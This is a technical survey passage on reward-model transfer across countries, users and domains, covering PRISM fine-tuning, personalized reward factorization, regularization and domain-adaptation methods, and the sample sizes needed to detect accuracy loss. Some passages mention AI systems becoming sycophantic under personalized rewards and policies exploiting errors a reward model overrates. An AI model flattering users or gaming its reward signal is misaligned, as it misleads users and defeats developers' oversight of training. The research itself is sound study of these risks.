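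Elle interprets the shared rankings as a consistent bias toward some groups, but they may have a simpler cause. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would favor none of them, yet it would still match a divided group better than a united one. Reward models with fairly flat scores could therefore rank groups alike even if they favored different answers. Flat scores would also be consistent with the models' poorer match with people at the political extremes. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the results may not describe current models.

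Telling the reward models which group to represent had little effect, and most models matched the groups better when they weren't told. Elle tried adding to the prompt a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the group's answer.

In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models score some groups' writing higher than others'. They gave eight reward models 2,000 research abstracts from each of eight academic fields, each with a prompt asking for an abstract to fit that paper's title. For every model, the average scores differed significantly in at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. This is weak evidence of bias, because a reward model's scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

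### Matching a stated need

People sometimes say what they want, and a single reward model could serve many groups if it took this into account. *RMGAP* tests this with 1,097 cases, each containing four responses to the same basic request. The responses differ in how formal, concise, technical, objective and well organized they are. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the best of the four. In a case about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

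Each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so judging general quality doesn't help. A reward model that ranked the responses in the same order for every prompt would get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best response 25% of the time. The best of the 24 models tested reached 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on picking the best of four. Implicit reward models were the weakest kind, and the two in the main results scored about 55% and 30% on these measures, about five points above a model that ignored the prompt.

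The 8-billion-parameter model that was most accurate on pairs picked the best response in 56% of chat cases but only 42% of reasoning cases. It was also more accurate on pairs in chat than in reasoning. If it judged each of the three pairs in a choice with 70% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would pick the best response only about 34% of the time. It did so 49% of the time, so its errors must cluster in certain cases.

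*RMGAP* uses prompts and responses written by language models rather than preferences sampled from real populations. Language models also did most of the quality control, though people inspected a random 20% of the cases. The prompts state or strongly imply what the user needs, while many real users who prefer brief answers never say so. A reward model with a perfect score can follow stated preferences, but it may still misjudge what people in another country want when they ask an ordinary question.

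### Testing one population's rewards on another

A direct test would train a reward model on one group's comparisons, measure its accuracy on another group's, and compare it with a model trained on the second group. Few such tests exist. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used PRISM comparisons from seven countries and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small general reward model on each country's comparisons. The original model came from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The table shows pairwise accuracy on comparisons by other people from the same country.

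| Country | General model | Fine-tuned on the country |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% |
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% |

On average, the general model made about 9% more errors than the fine-tuned ones. Only the fine-tuned models had seen PRISM data, so this gap doesn't measure only the effect of moving between countries. Some of their advantage probably came from learning about PRISM's prompts and the chat models that wrote its replies, which a model trained on Canadians' comparisons would also have learned. Testing the Canadian model on Mexican comparisons would separate the effect of country from the effect of training on PRISM, but Oh and colleagues don't report such a test in their main results.

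PRISM also has few people from most countries. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), PRISM's 1,500 participants include 300 from the United Kingdom and 300 from the United States, chosen to match each country's census in age, gender and ethnicity. The other 900 came from 33 separate country studies, which averaged about 27 people each. Oh and colleagues reserved 15% of each country's users for testing, which would be about four people in a country with an average number of participants.

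PRISM participants' choices are hard to predict even without a change of population. *PEBS* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on PRISM participants from many countries, reached 64% accuracy on 278 new people from the same pool. With 1,000 test comparisons, that accuracy would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, or more if a few people supplied most of the comparisons. A test would therefore need a lot of data to detect a modest drop in accuracy when the model is applied to a different country.

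The British and American samples are large enough for a better test, but participants wrote their own prompts. A difference in accuracy could therefore come from the questions people asked as well as their tastes. Community Alignment includes some prompts that several users answered, which would help separate these two causes, as long as researchers also accounted for the recruitment effects in its data.

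*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses PRISM to compare training on all the raters, on a subset representative of the United States, and on panels chosen by sortition, a lottery designed to produce a representative group. It examines how the selection of raters affects the behavior of the trained policies, not how well one group's reward model predicts another group's choices.

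### Adapting to one person

Instead of hoping that a pooled reward fits a new user, a developer can learn what people tend to disagree about and then ask the user a few questions. Barreto and colleagues propose a reward of the form

$$r_h(x,y) = \phi(x,y)\cdot w_h,$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of features of the response that everyone shares, and $w_h$ is a list of weights for person $h$. Suppose the features are brevity and warmth. One response is brief and neutral, with features (1, 0), and another is long and warm, with features (0, 1). A person with weights (1, 0.5) gives them scores of 1 and 0.5 and chooses the brief one 62% of the time. A person with weights (−1, 0.5) gives them scores of −1 and 0.5 and chooses the long one 82% of the time.

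A language model learns the features during training, so nobody has to name them in advance. It also learns a set of weights for each rater, which requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights. Fitting them is an ordinary logistic regression with a few dozen unknowns, so it needs much less data than training a separate reward model.

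#### More people, not just more comparisons

Barreto and colleagues also bound how far a model's average loss on its training data can be from its average loss over the whole population. With $m$ raters who each make $n$ comparisons, and when $m$ is large, the bound is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)},$$

and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies from one comparison to another by the same person, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from person to person. More comparisons per rater reduce only the first term in the parentheses, while more raters reduce both. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different person. However, a single comparison per person would show nothing about which preferences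 go together, so learning the features requires at least some raters to make several.

#### Results with simulated users

To control how much people disagreed, Barreto and colleagues invented users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs, or how many synonyms of the prompt's words it contained. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback responses labeled by 60 of these users. They didn't give the model the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own features, 32 in all. They then adapted it to 500 new users.

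| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy for that user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A standard reward model that treated everyone alike was 62.6% accurate. Compared with this baseline, adapting to each user lowered accuracy with five comparisons or fewer and raised it considerably with ten or more. Learning the features from labeled raters was essential. Refitting only the last layer of the standard model to each user with ten comparisons gave 62.9% accuracy, hardly better than no adaptation. The large language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than guessing when given ten of the user's choices in their prompt.

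Adaptation also helped when the raters and users came from different populations. In one experiment, new users had a 65% chance of liking each property, while the researchers varied that chance for the raters. A mismatch hurt both kinds of model, but it hurt the standard one much more. This experiment does test transfer between populations, though all the people were simulated and differed only in how much they liked the same 13 properties.

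#### Reward models in place of people

Barreto and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using existing reward models in place of people. They labeled UltraFeedback with eight reward models and took the scores of ten others from a dataset called PersonalLLM. They trained on all but one and adapted to the remaining one with 50 comparisons. The adapted model matched or beat the standard one in most cases. They expect a larger advantage with individual people, because each of these reward models already averages over many people's tastes. But they kept only comparisons on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, which leaves out the many cases where adaptation can't help.

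Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same kind of model in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. For one dataset, they had GPT-4o play 1,500 users based on PRISM participants' self-descriptions, and collected about 110,000 simulated preferences. They also ran a small experiment with human users. Language models may be more consistent than the people they play, so it is still uncertain how many comparisons a real user would have to make.

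#### Can a short list of features describe everyone?

The method works only if people differ in a limited number of ways and the raters cover them. If none of the raters cared whether an answer followed a religious dietary rule, the model would probably not learn that feature, and without it, no set of weights could express a new user's concern for the rule.

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, offer some evidence that a short list of categories can describe most reasons for preferring one response to another. They asked GPT-4o to explain 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena and grouped the nearly 5,000 distinct preferences in its explanations. They found that 21 categories covered more than 89% of these preferences. When 50 people judged why a response had won, they selected "other reasons" only 8% of the time. But the most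 common categories were clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, which almost everyone values, so the study doesn't show that a few numbers can describe most differences between people.

#### Should a reward model fit each person?

A reward model that closely fits one person may reward things that other people have good reason to reject. If a user prefers answers that deny an established fact, a reward model trained on enough of that user's comparisons would score such answers highly. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that personalization could encourage sycophancy, reinforce people's existing views and contribute to polarization.

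They reply that pooled rewards also have a drawback, because averaging leaves out people with minority views. They suggest that developers collect data in a way that separates differences of taste from denial of facts or breaches of widely shared ethical norms. Finally, they argue that the language model limits the harm. If the reward model only chooses among responses the language model has written, and those are all accurate and ethical, personalization mainly affects things like style. That argument works for best-of-n but not for reinforcement learning, which changes the responses the language model writes.

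*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, takes a similar position. It treats the ability to represent diverse preferences as an important step but does not recommend that developers satisfy every preference. It mentions personalization within bounds as one consideration.

Someone then has to set the bounds, which Oh and colleagues do in their country models by giving less weight to comparisons that strongly contradict the general reward model. With their formula and a temperature setting of 1, a comparison counts for 14% as much as usual if the general model scored the rejected response 2 points higher than the chosen one. They say they don't assume the general model is correct, and that a strong contradiction may be an annotator's mistake. But it may also be a sincere minority view, and their method reduces its influence in both cases.

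## What reduces transfer error, and by how much?

Labeling comparisons from the target is the most dependable way to reduce transfer error, and it can take relatively few. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a general reward model on 3,000 comparisons of summaries, and it ranked 75.6% of test pairs correctly. A model trained on all 92,000 available comparisons ranked 77.8% correctly. Methods that need no target labels avoid the expense of labeling, but their gains vary widely between tests.

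### With no data from the target

A reward model's new output layer starts with random weights, and early in training it can distort features that the language model learned from far more text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to prevent this by keeping the original text-generating layer and training it alongside the new one. Both layers read the same internal representations, also called hidden states. The combined loss is

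$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

The first part of the training loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. In the version that worked best, the second part falls as the model gives the preferred response a higher probability. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two. Unlike anchoring, which penalizes any change in the representations, this method allows changes that keep them useful for writing text.

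Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback and tested them on other datasets. The first two rows are for a 2B Gemma model and the third is for a 7B Mistral model.

| Test | Ordinary, 40,000 | Regularized, 40,000 | Ordinary, 400,000 | Regularized, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 78.7% | 73.4% | 79.8% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 73.0% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
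| RewardBench | 68.2% | 78.3% | 76.3% | 79.5% |

On all three tests, the regularized model did better with 40,000 comparisons than the ordinary one did with 400,000. Leaving the language model's features unchanged gave only 66.4% on HHH-Alignment with the larger training set, so the features need some adjustment. An ensemble of three models scored 76.8% on the same test. Regularization also reduced overoptimization. When Mistral-based reward models were used to select from up to 405 responses, the score given by a reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback rose by about 1.5 points with the regularized model and 0.5 with the ordinary one.

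Other researchers had less success with the method. Wang and colleagues found that it raised an 8B model's RewardBench accuracy from 74.1% to 77.4% but lowered a 3B model's from 72.8% to 71.2%. In three of the four tests in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), it did worse on average than ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues' own method gave more consistent gains. They first trained a generative reward model to write two responses to each prompt, using pairs with no preference labels, then trained it on preferences. They also used label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence. Together, these steps raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% for the 8B model and from 78.8% to 83.6% for the 3B model. Smoothing alone accounted for less than one percentage point of the gain. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference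 Learning* (Jia, 2024) instead uses meta-learning to train a general reward model, and reports better results than strong baselines on 22 unfamiliar data distributions.

These benchmark gains don't show how much of the transfer loss the methods removed, because measuring that requires a comparison with a model trained on target labels. Le and colleagues made that comparison for anchoring and found that most of the loss remained.

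### With unlabeled data from the target

A developer often has plenty of prompts and responses from the target but no judgments of them. Wu and Choudhury's method, called DIAL, uses this material to make the source and target look alike to the reward model. It has two losses. The source loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on labeled source comparisons. The domain loss measures how far apart the source and target representations are:

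$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}} = \max_d\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[d(h)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[d(h)\big]\Big).$$

Here $h$ is the representation of a prompt and response, and $d$ is a small network called the critic. Training adjusts the critic to give source examples higher scores than target examples, with a limit on how steeply its scores can change. The largest gap the critic can achieve is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the source representations would have to move to match the target ones. Training then adjusts the language model to shrink that gap while still ranking the source comparisons correctly.

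Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL with a 2B Gemma model on four kinds of transfer:

- From English answers on three Reddit forums to Korean, Thai and Chinese translations.
- From formal rewrites of Reddit posts to the original posts, with their slang and errors.
- From 10 labeled safety comparisons to the full dataset they came from, with 130,000 unlabeled examples.
- From short fragments of students' arguments to whole essays.

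The table gives averages. The last row is the rank correlation with human scores, and the others are pairwise accuracy.

| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Trained on target labels | Share of the gap DIAL closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across languages | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.66 | All |
| Clean to noisy | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.73 | Just over half |
| Few-shot to full | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.00 | About half |
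| Simple to complex | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.86 | One seventh |

DIAL's gain across languages is large relative to the accuracy lost in transfer. Each test set had about 1,000 pairs, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points, but DIAL improved accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language. A model trained on both source and target labels still did better, with an accuracy of 0.68. On essays, DIAL's gain was small compared with the gain from training on target labels, and hidden-state regularization did slightly better than DIAL, with a correlation of 0.562.

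In the first three tests, the source and target preferences came from the same dataset, so only the cases changed. The essay test also changed what people were judging, since a good essay is more than a collection of good fragments. That may be one reason DIAL closed so little of the gap.

Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL during reinforcement learning, treating the policy's latest responses as the unlabeled target. On questions that sound harmful but may not be, such as how to kill a Python process, the policy was quicker to learn when to answer and when to refuse. It also did better on a separate evaluation set.

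#### How matching can make errors worse

Wu and Choudhury prove that the target error is at most the source error plus a multiple of the distance between source and target. Their proof assumes that the same true reward applies to both, and it measures the distance between the original texts, not their representations. Making the representations match can destroy information that the right answer depends on.

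Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which making source and target inputs match causes transfer to fail. Source inputs are numbers from −1 to 0, and the right answer is "yes" above −0.5. Target inputs are numbers from 1 to 2, and the right answer is "yes" below 1.5. A single rule, "yes" between −0.5 and 1.5, is right for both. Adding 1 to every source number and subtracting 1 from every target number makes the two sets match perfectly, since both now run from 0 to 1. But "yes" is now right above 0.5 for the source and below 0.5 for the target, so a rule that is always right on the source is always wrong on the target.

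Matching source and target representations also makes it harder to correct for differences in how people judge the two. Suppose source annotators prefer refusals and target users prefer direct answers. A reward model that can tell source prompts from target prompts could learn both preferences from a few target labels. If matching makes the two indistinguishable, the output layer has to score refusals the same way for both groups. Zhao and colleagues' bound on the target error includes a separate term for differences in judgment, and making the inputs more alike doesn't reduce that term.

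Matching can fail if the source and target contain different proportions of good responses, even when people agree about every response. Suppose half the source responses are harmful but only 10% of the target responses are. If the representations match perfectly, a model that classifies every source response correctly will label half the target responses harmful, so at least 40% of its target labels will be wrong. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) emphasizes that the bound applies to any matching algorithm.

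In Zhao and colleagues' digit-recognition experiments, target accuracy rose within the first 10 iterations, then gradually declined while source accuracy kept improving. A developer without target labels wouldn't know when to stop training.

Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a related risk for a test in which the model had to pick the odd one out from five foods. If the source lists contained four fruits and a vegetable, and the target lists contained four vegetables and a fruit, the model could align fruits with vegetables and still learn only to avoid fruit, which is the wrong rule for the target. In the test itself, DIAL raised average accuracy on new food categories from 32% to 56%, where guessing gives 20%.

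### Inferring a robot user's intent

A robot can sometimes reuse a reward by working out which new objects play the same role as familiar ones. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The learned reward may favor paintbrushes but score molding clay arbitrarily, even though the person would want the clay packed too.

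GIFT gives a language model (GPT-4o) descriptions of the person's demonstrations and of other movements in the same scene, such as the shortest path to the goal. The language model infers an intent that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, the model classifies each one as relevant or irrelevant to that intent. GIFT then uses the original reward function, unchanged, to evaluate the robot's movements as if each relevant object were its familiar counterpart. For example, it treats molding clay as a paintbrush. It treats irrelevant objects as distractors.

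Amin and colleagues simulated four tasks with a robot arm: carrying a mug, sweeping items away from a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. They used more than 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing. For each scene, they measured how often the reward identified the preferred movement in 250 pairs. They compared GIFT with methods that matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by asking the language model without giving it an intent. GIFT did about 20% better than the next best method on the backpack and drawer tasks and 7% better on the other two. Matching by appearance or description could confuse a toothbrush or a broomstick with a paintbrush.

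On a physical robot, GIFT also favored packing the molding clay and storing a phone with the valuables. But the preferences in the simulations came from a reward the researchers specified, and they didn't compare GIFT with a reward retrained on the new objects. The method also needs clean written descriptions of the objects and has no option to abstain when the intent is unclear. It addresses changes in the objects, so it wouldn't help if a new user wanted something different.

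### Estimating the loss from a small sample

Before using a reward model on a new target, a developer can ask people to judge some target pairs and count how many the model ranks correctly. If the pairs are independent and the observed accuracy is $p$, an approximate 95% interval for the true accuracy is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the model gets 70 of 100 pairs right, its estimated accuracy is 70%, plus or minus 9 points (61% to 79%). The next table shows how many pairs it takes to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, if the model's accuracy on the source is 75%.

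| True accuracy on the target | Drop | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 points | About 70 |
| 65% | 10 points | About 160 |
| 70% | 5 points | About 600 |
| 72% | 3 points | About 1,700 |

A check on 100 pairs would therefore catch a severe failure but would usually miss a loss of about 5 points, the average Le and colleagues found between datasets with the same purpose. Related pairs provide less information. If the 100 pairs come from 10 tasks, and the model's results on two pairs from the same task have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 53 independent pairs, and the margin of error grows from 9 points to 12.

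Accuracy may also drop because the target is harder to judge, so the drop alone doesn't measure transfer loss. To separate the two effects, the developer can fine-tune a copy of the model on some of the target labels and test both versions on the rest. If fine-tuning raises accuracy by 6 points, the transfer loss was probably at least that large, subject to the margin of error.

Testing the fine-tuned and original models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the fine-tuned model gets 70 of 100 pairs right and the original gets 60. If they judged separate sets of 100, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −3 to 23 points. If they judged the same pairs, and the fine-tuned model alone was right on 15 and the original alone on 5, the interval would run from about 1 to 19 points.

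A small sample can easily miss rare errors. If people check 100 responses and find none that the reward model badly overrates, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and a policy could learn to produce those responses. The developer therefore needs to check the policy's own outputs again after training. If nobody has sampled the target yet, the developer can instead use the forecast intervals from earlier transfers.

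### Choosing among existing reward models

A developer who already has several reward models for related tasks can choose among them by comparing the policies trained with them. This can be more informative than pairwise accuracy, which barely predicted how much the cross-lingual reward models would improve summaries. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the available reward models to choose which responses people compare while a new policy is being trained.

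Each existing reward model has a policy that maximizes its score under the usual penalty. At each step, the algorithm chooses one of these policies, or the policy in training, to write responses for people to compare. It picks the one that could plausibly have the highest win rate against the policy in training. A policy that has won 6 of 10 comparisons might therefore get another trial before one that has won 62 of 100, because with so few comparisons its true win rate could be much higher. Once the policy in training overtakes the others, the algorithm returns to ordinary learning.

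Their theory explains why a good policy is also a good source of comparisons. Learning the best policy requires comparisons between the kinds of response it would give. Because of the penalty, a policy whose overall value is close to the best can't make those responses too unlikely. But the guarantee can be very loose, because it contains a factor of roughly $e^{2R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is almost 500 million.

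Huang and colleagues tested a practical version of the method on news summaries, with an 80-million-parameter T5 model as the policy and a larger reward model in place of human judges. Two of the four imperfect reward models measured similarity to expert summaries, and the other two used probabilities from larger T5 models. After three rounds, the resulting policy beat one trained without transfer 54.0% of the time. It beat a policy that relied only on the worst of the four reward models 53.3% of the time, and one that relied only on the best 50.6% of the time. The method therefore avoided the harm of relying on a bad reward model, but it was only slightly better than using no transfer.

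### Labeling the target

Wang and colleagues' result with 3,000 comparisons depended on starting from a broadly trained reward model, whose training data probably included some summaries. In another experiment, they trained a model on 5,000 labeled comparisons of summaries and varied the unlabeled text it learned from beforehand.

| Unlabeled text used first | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
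| General responses, without summaries | 67.4% |
| General responses, including summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Unlabeled target text added 7.3 points over general text without summaries, with the same number of target labels for every model. In Wu and Choudhury's language tests, however, training a model to predict target text while it learned from source labels alone didn't raise its average accuracy.

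Adapting to one person can take far fewer labels, as Barreto and colleagues found with simulated users, but only if the reward model has learned how people tend to differ. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) tests models that adapt from examples in their input, without further training. It finds that choices alone aren't enough to adapt to people unlike those in the training data, but that also recording how long each person took to choose helps.

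A developer can also have a larger language model supply the target preferences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this on policies instead of reward models in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained an 8B Llama model to summarize Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. A language model judge preferred the Llama model's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time. Fine-tuning on human-written news summaries raised this to 55%, and fine-tuning on a larger model's summaries raised it to 83%.

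The gain was much smaller when the source and target were more alike. For a 7B OLMo model moving from engineering questions to cooking questions, fine-tuning on a larger model's answers raised the win rate from 64.4% to 66.7%. Training on the larger model's output also made the policies' responses less varied. Because a language model judged the summaries, some of the 83% may reflect preferences that the judge shares with the larger model. Karouzos and colleagues compared the judge with people only on answers to questions, using 60 items from each domain. With 60 items, an agreement rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 12 points.
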